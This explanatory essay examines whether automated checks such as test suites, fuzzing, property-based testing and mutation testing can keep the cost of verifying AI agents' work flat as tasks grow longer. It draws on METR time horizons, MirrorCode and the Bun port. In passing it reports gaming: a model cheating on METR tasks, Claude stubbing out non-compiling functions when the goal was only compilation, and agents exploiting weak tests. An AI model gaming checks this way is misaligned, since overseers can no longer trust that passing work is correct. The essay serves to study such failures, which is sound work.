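# Whether automated checking tools can keep verification cost flat as AI tasks lengthen

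## What would flat checking costs mean?

Verification is the work of finding out whether a product does what it should. Software engineers verify code by reading it, running tests on it, and using automated tools to scan it for known kinds of mistake. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and try again when something breaks, now write much of the code. In late 2026 the best of them can finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week. Someone still has to check the result. If that person has to read everything the agent wrote, they lose much of the time they saved by delegating, and longer tasks give them more to read. Automated tools could keep longer tasks from taking more work to check, provided that the cost of running the tools and the losses from mistakes they miss do not also rise with task length.

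### The parts of a check

Suppose a shop wants a function that calculates the price of an order, with 10% off orders of €100 or more. This pricing rule is the *specification*, a statement of what the work should do that is precise enough to check against. An AI model writes the function, so the model is the *generator*. The shop then runs a test suite, a set of small programs that each feed the function an input and compare its output with the right answer. The test suite is a *checker*, which means any automated tool that evaluates the work. Other checkers include static analysers (which examine code without running it), proof checkers (which confirm a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification) and a second AI model acting as reviewer. The *oracle* is whatever supplies the right answers. Here it is an employee who worked out by hand that a €50 order costs €50 and a €200 order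 costs €180, but it could also be the shop's old pricing program.

Now suppose the generator wrote "more than 100" where the rule is "100 or more". Both tests pass because nobody thought to try an order of exactly €100, so the checker accepts a function that overcharges every customer whose order comes to that amount. Accepting wrong work like this is a *false pass*. A *false alarm* is the reverse, when the checker rejects work that meets the specification. Ten per cent off €150.55 leaves €135.495, and a test that expects €135.50 rejects a function that returns €135.49, although the specification has no rule on rounding. Both errors occur even though the tests run exactly as written.

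For larger programs, people judge a checker by counting errors and findings. If a program contains 20 errors and a checker raises 24 findings, of which 18 are real, its *recall* (the share of real errors it finds) is 18/20, or 90%, and its *precision* (the share of its findings that are real errors) is 18/24, or 75%. Both figures are needed, because a checker that flags every line has perfect recall but is useless.

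Both figures also depend on who wrote the code and how. A generator that can see the shop's two tests could pass them by returning 50 for 50 and 180 for 200, without calculating anything. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. A common defence is a *held-out check*, which the generator did not see in training and cannot see while working. If the generator and checker are both AI models, they may also misread a specification in the same way. *Correlated errors*, which the two make on the same cases more often than chance would produce, reduce the checker's recall on the mistakes that this generator makes.

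### How long is a long task?

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% *time horizon*, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a given model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures human working time, not the agent's running time. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, can count as long. This matters for checking because a checker can take separate problems one at a time, but a complex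 system may be harder to divide.

To get the horizon METR first times people. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure, engineers make about four attempts at a typical task, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks METR could not get usable timings and took an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every run a success or a failure. For each model METR fits a logistic curve:

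log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, α reflects the model's general ability, and β sets how fast p falls as tasks lengthen. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p = 0.8.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So picking the best of several runs, even with a perfect checker, would have avoided only some of the failures.

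Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since looked faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with a suite of 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. But only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed real people on just five of those, so estimates of long horizons are noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

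The measured horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026 METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the same runs gave a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

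The newest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, 2026, adds far longer tasks than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a human work week, and that the length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Results were much weaker where success was a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

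The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that noise in the timings may inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, with a correction of around 30% that could be anything from zero to 60%. Doublings can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

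A different limitation matters more for the cost of checking. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score, so somebody had written the specification and built the checker before the agent started. Most work doesn't come with both. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. These multiples are rough because Naam derived the benchmark estimates from a general capability index, not from METR's measurements of those models. A gap of that size would still mean that the horizon describes the kind of work that is easiest to check.

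### What goes into the cost

*Verification cost* is everything spent to learn whether a piece of work is acceptable, plus the expected loss from errors that get through. It has four parts:

verification cost = specifications and tests + machine time + human time on alarms + expected loss from false passes

The expected loss is the number of errors that survive checking multiplied by the average harm each one does. Verification cost has to include this loss, because otherwise checking nothing would minimize the total. Reducing one part of the total can also increase another. A stricter checker lets fewer errors through but raises more alarms for people to settle, and a fuller specification takes longer to write but avoids arguments about rounding.

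Even when the tests already exist, METR's evaluations take much longer than the computing alone. The roughly 1,000 agent runs behind a horizon estimate should in theory take about a day of computing, but the whole process takes METR at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure or tasks need repair and several human reviewers go through the runs flagged as possible reward hacks.

"Flat" can mean two things. Suppose a one-hour task takes ten minutes to check. If checking is *flat per task*, a 40-hour task also takes ten minutes to check. If it is *flat share*, checking stays at one sixth of the task's length, so the 40-hour task takes 6 hours 40 minutes to check. Flat share is enough to keep delegation worthwhile, but it limits how much work can be delegated if checking takes human time. A person who spends 40 hours a week checking can cover 240 hours' worth of work, however capable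 the agents become. Under flat per task, the same person can check 240 tasks a week of any length, so the amount of work checked grows as agents take on longer tasks.

It also matters whether human time or total cost stays flat. A team could hold its own hours steady by running ever more tests and AI reviewers, which would increase its computing costs. That may be an excellent bargain, since computing is often cheaper than engineers. But a claim that automation has kept checking flat could then be true of people's hours and not of the budget. Even if it is true of both, it could be false once the losses from false passes are counted.

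If checking gets more expensive as agents take on longer tasks, the people and companies using them have a growing reason to skip it and use capable systems whose work nobody has verified.

### Two ways errors can grow

How much checking a long task needs depends on how many errors it contains. Suppose a generator makes errors at a steady rate of 0.5 per hour of task length, and a checker catches 90% of them. A one-hour task starts with 0.5 errors on average, and 0.05 remain after checking. With the same generator and checker, a 40-hour task starts with an average of 20 errors, and 2 remain. If errors arrive independently, the chance that at least one survives rises from about 5% to about 86%.

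To get the 40-hour task back down to 0.05 surviving errors, the checker would have to miss only 0.05 of the 20 errors, a recall of 99.75%. In general, the share of errors a checker misses has to halve each time the task doubles in length. The obvious way to raise recall is to stack checkers. If each checker has 90% recall and their misses are independent, two catch 99% of the errors, which is still short of the target, and three catch 99.9%. The gain is smaller if their misses are correlated, and if all three miss the same tenth of the errors, the second and third add nothing.

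A steady error rate is a harsh assumption, though, because horizons lengthen when models fail less often per hour of work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If this chance, called the hazard rate, is λ per hour, the agent completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt). The 50% horizon is then ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ, the same formula as for a radioactive half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent completes a task twice as long as its horizon a quarter of the time.

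In Ord's model, an agent that makes 0.5 fatal errors an hour has a 50% horizon of 83 minutes and would complete a 40-hour task about twice in a billion attempts. Nobody would knowingly delegate a task with those odds. People are more likely to hand over longer tasks as models become able to do them. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. With a constant hazard rate, such a task contains 0.69 fatal errors on average, whether the task and the horizon are both one hour or both 40 hours. Leaving at most 0.05 errors uncaught requires a recall of about 93% in either case, so the required recall no longer rises with task length if the horizon grows to match.

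METR fits a different curve, the logistic one above, and Ord has since revised the constant-hazard model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis showing that every model tested is more likely to fail early in a task than late. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes over time. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and the estimate for the agents was about 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better still. The choice of curve hardly matters at the 50% point, but it matters a great deal for anyone hoping to skip checking. If an agent has a 40-hour horizon, someone who wants 99% success without a check could delegate tasks of about 35 minutes under a constant hazard, but only about two minutes under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

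The two cases probably describe different errors in the same piece of work. METR's scorers record whether a task succeeded, so the horizon reflects only errors serious enough to fail it. Work can pass and still contain a missed edge case that no test covers, or a structure that will be hard to change later. The horizon doesn't measure how fast those errors are becoming rarer, and the steady-rate arithmetic may be more accurate for them.

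Even for the errors that do become rarer, checking still means finding roughly one error in a much larger product. A checker that has to go through everything has forty times as much material in a 40-hour task as in a one-hour task, and false alarms may grow with the material. Suppose a checker with 90% recall raises 0.15 false alarms per hour of task length, and a person needs 15 minutes to settle each alarm, real or false. The one-hour task at a one-hour horizon then produces an average of 0.62 real findings and 0.15 false alarms, which take about 12 minutes to settle. The 40-hour task at a 40-hour horizon produces the same 0.62 real findings but 6 false alarms, so precision drops from 81% to 9% and the human time rises to about 99 minutes. The time per task grows more than eightfold, but it falls from 19% to 4% of the task's length. If each alarm takes 70 minutes to settle in the larger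 codebase instead of 15, the share is back at 19%.

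## What does a passing test suite show about a long task?

A passing test suite shows that the program behaved as expected in the cases someone thought to test. What this implies about other cases depends on how many cases were tested, how people chose them, and where the expected answers came from.

### Running a test is cheap, knowing the answer may not be

An assertion is a comparison that a test makes between actual and expected results, and one test can contain many assertions. Developers keep their tests and rerun the whole suite after every change, so tests written once can check a program thousands of times, and each rerun takes only machine time.

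Expected results are harder to get than inputs. Suppose the shop's pricing function accepts any order from €0.01 to €10,000. A computer could run the function on all million possible inputs in seconds. But the employee who worked out the answers for €50 and €200 by hand would need about four years of full-time work to do the rest, at 30 seconds each. Computer scientists call the difficulty of finding out what a program should have returned the *oracle problem*. If the shop still has its old pricing program, the problem mostly goes away, because the shop can run both programs on all million orders and look for differences. The mistake at exactly €100 would show up at once.

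Trying every input works only for very small programs. If the function took three item prices instead of one total, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 32 years. Real programs also read files, wait for networks and respond to long sequences of user actions, so any test suite covers only a tiny sample of the possible cases.

A random sample of tests can still be good evidence of a low failure rate. If a program fails on a share q of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so 3,000 random tests without a failure are good evidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The formula doesn't depend on the program's size. With an oracle and a random sample, the same 3,000 tests would be equally strong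 evidence for a 40-hour task and a one-hour task, so the number of tests needed per task would stay flat as tasks lengthen.

Developers rarely draw their tests at random. They try the cases that occur to them, which are often the cases that occurred to whoever wrote the code. The failure rate q is also an average over all uses, so a program with 40 commands could have one rarely used command that never works and still fail less than once in 1,000 uses. Running 3,000 tests on each command would catch that, but it takes 40 times as many tests, and the number grows with the program. Computers can handle that growth if an oracle supplies the answers, but a person who has to work out each answer can't.

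### Programs rebuilt from their behaviour

*MirrorCode*, a 2026 benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, offers close to ideal conditions for testing. The AI has to rebuild each of 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics, without seeing the source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run any number of times but can't look inside. It has no internet access.

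Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch AI took them from the original programs' test suites and from real-world data, and used language models to help generate more. To pass a test, the rebuilt program must match the original's output character for character, including error messages. To prevent reward hacking, Epoch holds out 34% of the tests on average. It also scores the rebuilt program in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so an agent can't pass by submitting a wrapper around it. When Epoch explicitly told agents to cheat to get a high score, none succeeded with the current setup.

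The best-known result concerns gotree, an evolutionary-tree toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one edge case in a little-used command for editing date annotations. Epoch counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so gotree remains unsolved, though Epoch considers the rebuild near-perfect.

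The held-out tests are better evidence than the visible ones, because the agent could keep revising its code until the visible ones passed. If gotree has the average share of held-out tests, it has about 680. Even if the one failure was among these, a calculation like the one above puts the failure rate below about 0.7% for inputs like those tested. Nobody had to read 16,000 lines to learn this, and a reader would very likely have missed the date-annotation error.

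Larger programs were harder. The targets include Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, which Clark (2026) lists at 61,000 lines. At launch, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch's current leaderboard drops the small programs, and its scores aren't comparable with the launch figures. It runs the 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages each, with three attempts per task and up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Epoch says the benchmark is not fully solved.

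Two problems call for caution in using the results to judge the models. The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch screened for memorization and found that AI rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorization doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them. The estimates of how long the tasks would take humans are also uncertain. In an Epoch AI podcast recorded before the release, Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, called such estimates guesses without data behind them. Neither problem affects the checking, though. A program that a model partly remembers still has to print the right output to pass the tests.

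Checking takes little effort because anyone who thinks of a new input can run the original program to get the right answer. The same answers work for every attempt and every programming language, so Epoch gets 132 tasks out of its 22 public programs. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark similar to *MirrorCode*, also relies on the original program. Under its rules, the executable and its documentation are the only source of truth.

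The oracle helps the agent do the task as well as helping to check the result. According to Adamczewski, agents can keep going for so long on these tasks because they know exactly what the program has to do and can measure their progress. Long tasks without an oracle may therefore be harder both to do and to check, and success on *MirrorCode* doesn't show that agents could manage equally long work from a vague request.

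### The Bun port

Companies often want to replace an old program, and in those cases the old program supplies the oracle. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, had Claude translate it from Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation. Sumner isn't a neutral source, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

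The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. Claude, with about 64 copies running at a time, produced a Rust version in 11 days for around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The change added about a million lines to the project. Reading them at 1,000 lines an hour would have taken a person roughly six months.

Most of that reading never happened, because Bun already had a test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The tests are TypeScript programs that run on Bun, so they could test the Rust version exactly as they had tested the Zig one. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with 1.39 million assertions. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted, and he had checked by hand that the tests were really running.

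In addition to the test suite, at least two further copies of Claude reviewed each change and looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies, and he read a lot of the code himself next to the original. We therefore can't tell how the port would have turned out with the tests alone. It would have gone badly with a weaker check, because when the goal was only to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins.

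By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. All of them had been through a suite with over a million assertions. Four that he explains in detail give a good idea of what it missed:

- One line of code both checked a value and registered a file for live reloading. Rust removes checks of this kind from the version that users get, and the registration disappeared along with the check. The developers' own debugging version worked fine.
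- Reading a certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes crashed the program. The old version had ignored the last byte.
- Claude had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the limit on stored long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects were big enough to hit it.
- An update command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

In each case the old Bun would have given the right answer, but no test covered the situation. These are sampling failures, which more comparisons between the two versions could have exposed. But a comparison with the original also treats any bug in the original as correct behaviour. For example, the port copied an indexing error from the Zig code, and the error became reachable only when the limit on file names dropped.

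Nineteen known regressions is a small number for a job of this size. If three engineer-years are about 6,000 hours, that is roughly one per 300 hours of human work, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs that the old one still had. But people find regressions by using the software, so some may have gone unnoticed. Later release notes, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), list fixes for 166 issues, but that figure covers the whole product and so doesn't show how many regressions were missed.

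Passing the tests also wasn't enough to ship. Sumner writes that at the merge he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it. Bun (2026) announced the first stable Rust version on August 20, 14 weeks after the suite passed. In between, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Fuzzing avoids part of the oracle problem because a crash is wrong whatever the correct output would have been. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

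Some of those 14 weeks went into new features, so checking took less time than that. Users still noticed the wait, and Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complains of a series of missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed code changes). Prisma, a database company, put the Rust version into production before its release and says it based that decision on test results. The old version had leaked memory and lost connections, so Prisma knew which failures to test for, and the new version handled them.

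### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Most coding tasks start from a bug report or a feature request, not from a finished program whose behaviour the new code has to match. A developer then writes the code and a few tests. SWE-bench and the benchmarks that followed it turn past changes of this kind into tasks for AI. A model gets the code as it was before the change and a description of what to do. Its patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that the developers added with their own solution and doesn't break the existing ones.

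Such tests can be too weak, like the shop's two tests, or too strict. A suite that requires the pricing function to be called "apply_discount" would reject correct code if nobody had specified that name.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for both kinds of fault. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, which are meant to be longer and more realistic than those in the original SWE-Bench. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

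The faults fell into four main groups. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers and the AI-assisted review disagreed most about these weak tests. The engineers picked them as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review for only 4.1%. This suggests that weak tests are the hardest fault to spot, which makes sense because they don't produce the failed attempts that expose an over-strict test.

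The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70% on those alone, so at least 10 of the 80 points came from broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. It had recommended this benchmark only after finding design and contamination problems in an earlier one, SWE-bench Verified.

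Checking the tests took 1,430 reviews, with five engineers reviewing each of 286 tasks. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag didn't get this review, so some of them may be broken too. A company that wants to rely on tests for its own long tasks also needs someone to check whether the tests are any good.

UTBoost, a 2025 project by Yu and colleagues, used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. It found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. Correcting these results changed the scores of 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 40.9% of those on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version. EvalPlus had found the same weakness in tests of short functions in 2023. The SWE-bench result matters more here because it involved patches for real projects and tests that professional developers had written for their own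 use.

The developers who wrote those tests hadn't necessarily done a bad job. OpenAI points out that people write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, often after a long discussion that the AI never sees. Such tests may work well for colleagues who know what the change was for and also read the code, but they work less well as the only check on a solution that nobody anticipated. Maintainers also reject some patches that pass, for reasons no test measures. An agent that trains against weak tests can learn to exploit them.

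### Where the oracle comes from

*MirrorCode* and Bun were able to use tests that didn't assume any particular solution because a working program had established the right answers before the task began. In SWE-bench, the tests came with the original solution, so they could depend on its incidental details or fail to check whatever its author took for granted.

New work can sometimes use an existing oracle too. Willison (2026) collects examples of *conformance suites*, tests designed to run against different implementations of the same standard. Bun uses the test suite of Node.js, the older program it aims to replace, in much this way. Bun 1.4 passes 403 of 415 Node.js tests for handling web traffic but only 22 of 110 for the inspector debugging interface. Even when Bun's developers are writing something new, they can measure how much is missing because Node.js already defines what the new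 code should do.

An oracle like this saves work only when it already exists. If each of Bun's 60,624 tests had taken ten minutes to write, the whole suite would have taken about 10,000 hours, well over the 6,000 that Sumner's estimate implies for porting the program by hand. The port reused those tests and only had to run them. A team that delegates a program of the same size, with no predecessor and no standard to follow, would have to produce the expected answers itself, and it would need more of them the more the program is supposed to do.

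## Can tests be generated as fast as code?

A language model can write a test suite in minutes, so a team with no older program to compare against could have AI write the tests as well as the code. If those tests were good enough, nobody would have to read the code. In *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code*, Lavigne (2026) writes that an experiment changed his mind on this, and that he now thinks such code always needs verifying but doesn't always need reading line by line. But every test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's output is correct, and a model that writes many tests may get the expected results wrong. Some techniques avoid this problem by checking things that nobody has to work out by hand.

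### Property-based testing

*Property-based testing* checks a rule that should hold for every input, rather than comparing one output with one expected answer. For example, an encoder might compress text made of letters by replacing each run of equal letters with the letter and a count, so "aaab" becomes "a3b1". A decoder reverses this. The obvious rule to check is the round trip, meaning that encoding a text and then decoding it should give back the original.

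The programmer writes the rule and describes what inputs look like. A tool such as the Python library Hypothesis then generates random inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. When it finds one, it tries smaller versions until it has a minimal counterexample. Suppose the decoder reads only one digit of each count. It works for runs of up to nine letters but fails on "a12", and Hypothesis would probably reduce that failure to ten a's in a row.

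A round-trip test encodes a text, decodes it and compares the result with the original, so nobody has to supply an expected output. The generator still has to produce an input that fails. If a bug appears only when a text has ten equal letters in a row, the chance that 200 random texts of 20 letters each include such an input is less than one in a billion. Using only the letters a and b raises the chance to about 90%. The rule also has to be strong enough to catch wrong code, and this one would pass an encoder and decoder that both return the text unchanged.

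Business rules are harder. A plausible rule for the shop's pricing function, that a larger order should never cost less than a smaller one, would raise a false alarm on correct code, because with 10% off from €100, an order of €99.99 costs more than an order of €100. A rule that prices are never negative is safe, but it misses the overcharge at exactly €100. Only a rule that specifies the discount itself would catch that mistake, and someone who knows the shop's policy has to supply it.

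AI agents can propose rules by reading code and documentation. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent looked for rules that each module was meant to follow, wrote Hypothesis tests for them, and examined any failures before reporting a bug. It produced 984 reports for $5,474. One real bug was in NumPy, a numerical library, where a function sometimes returned negative random numbers even though it never should.

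Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 50 bug reports from the top 80%, as ranked by an AI-assigned score. They found 56% valid, with a confidence interval of 42% to 70%, and considered only 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with the highest score, 18 were valid. The cost of $9.93 per valid bug leaves out the time people spend reviewing reports, and someone would have to read about three for each one worth passing on.

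That reading can be difficult. The two researchers' first verdicts agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. For example, the agent found that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendars.

The agent ran once per module and averaged about one report per module, so the amount of computing and the number of reports to read both grow with the size of the program. Verification's share of the total work stays flat at best, because rules that connect several modules would need extra tests.

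Nobody knows how many bugs the agent missed in those packages. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured recall by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests missed but that property-based tests can catch, so the results don't apply to bugs in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 83.4% of the planted bugs and Opus 4.8 found 81.2% when told to use Hypothesis and test everything in the documentation. When asked only for a failing test, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one bug and found 39.3%.

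Opus 4.8's recall under the fuller instructions fell from 88% for the simplest bugs to 76% for those that involve several function calls or operations. This is a bad sign for long tasks, since larger programs have more functions that can interact. Across the models, most of the misses that the researchers examined occurred because the generated inputs didn't include any that trigger the bug.

### Fuzzing

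Fuzzing, which Bun's developers used before their release, needs even less from a person. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on the results. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. If an input reaches a part that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

Suppose someone fixes the decoder to read counts of any length. The fuzzer starts from "a3b1", happens to repeat a digit, and gets "a33b1". This is the first input to reach the code for a second digit, so the fuzzer keeps it. Later changes add more digits, until "a3333333333b1" makes the decoder write over three billion a's and run out of memory.

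The fuzzer detects an error only when the program crashes. A decoder that turned "a3" into two a's instead of three would not crash, so the fuzzer would miss the error unless someone added another check, such as encoding a string, decoding the result and comparing it with the original.

A fuzzer can save a lot of computing by keeping inputs that reach new code. If a program accepts only files that start with a particular four-byte code, blind guessing takes about four billion tries on average. If the program checks one byte at a time, the fuzzer can keep each input that gets one byte further, and about a thousand well-placed changes may be enough. Larger programs have more such checks, and fuzzing has no natural stopping point.

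People also have to write *harnesses*, small programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to a function in the right form. A large library may need many of them. OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a companion to Google's OSS-Fuzz service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, uses language models to write them. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) compares OSS-Fuzz-Gen with two other systems on 86 functions from 30 C projects in OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz-Gen gives a model source code related to a chosen function, and more code if the harness needs fixing. Another system, Sherpa, uses an agent that picks functions an attacker could reach, then writes, compiles and repairs the harnesses itself.

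AI is well suited to this work because a model's misunderstanding of the function can't make a crash count as correct behavior. The model can still write a harness that calls the function in a way its documentation forbids, and any resulting crash would be a false alarm.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* checks the tests instead of the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small fault, such as a "greater than" changed to "greater than or equal to". It then runs the test suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has *killed* it.

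mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

Suppose a tool makes 12 mutants of the encoder, and the only test is the round trip. Two mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, a loop that moves forward one letter at a time might now stop "at or after" the end of the text instead of "at" the end. No test can kill these *equivalent mutants*, so they don't count toward the score. If the round trip kills 8 of the other 10, the mutation score is 80%.

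One of the two surviving mutants no longer groups repeated letters, so it encodes "aaab" as "a1a1a1b1". The decoder still restores the original text, so the round-trip test passes even though the encoder now makes the text longer. An ordinary test that expects "a3b1" kills this mutant and raises the mutation score to 90%.

Mutation testing uses the original program as its oracle, since a test kills a mutant by distinguishing it from the original. It therefore measures whether a test suite would detect a change, but it can't show that the original program was correct.

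Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time. If a program and its test suite both double in size, running every test on every mutant takes about four times as long. Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 30,779 mutants of Closure, a compiler with 724,089 lines of code, for *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). If the test suite took ten minutes to run, testing every mutant would keep one machine busy for 214 days. Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line, or by mutating only recently edited code, and Google and Meta use restricted versions of mutation testing. People still have to spend time on the surviving mutants, because no program can always tell whether a survivor is equivalent to the original program or the tests are too weak.

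### Why coverage is a poor guide

Developers more often measure *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. Measuring it takes a single run of the suite. But a test can reach full coverage of the encoder without checking its output.

Inozemtseva and Holmes examined how well a test suite's coverage predicts its ability to detect faults. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five Java programs and counted the mutants that each suite detected. Suites with higher coverage usually detected more, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero.

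Coverage is somewhat more useful for comparing AI models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the study with 101,123 tests by 11 models and real bugs from Java projects. When the tests were written for correct code, models with higher average branch coverage (the share of outcomes of if-statements and similar decisions that the tests reach) also caught more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Among suites by the same model, the correlations were typically below 0.2. When the code already contained the bug, coverage predicted bug detection poorly in every comparison. A team could therefore use coverage to choose a model, but not to judge whether that model's tests have found the bugs in the current code.

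Other evidence suggests that the oracle, which defines a test's expected results, is a large part of the problem. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examined bugs in libraries for language models and found that 25.9% had escaped tests that ran every faulty line, because the expected results were missing or wrong.

### Tests that record the bug

A model that writes tests from existing code has to infer what the code is for, and it can mistake a bug for intended behaviour. Zhao and colleagues show this with a Java function that compares texts. The function should treat two copies of "abc" as equal even if the program stores them in different formats, but a buggy version returns "false". A model wrote a test that requires "true" when given the correct version, but one that requires "false" when given the buggy version. The second test passes on the buggy code and will fail once someone fixes the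 bug.

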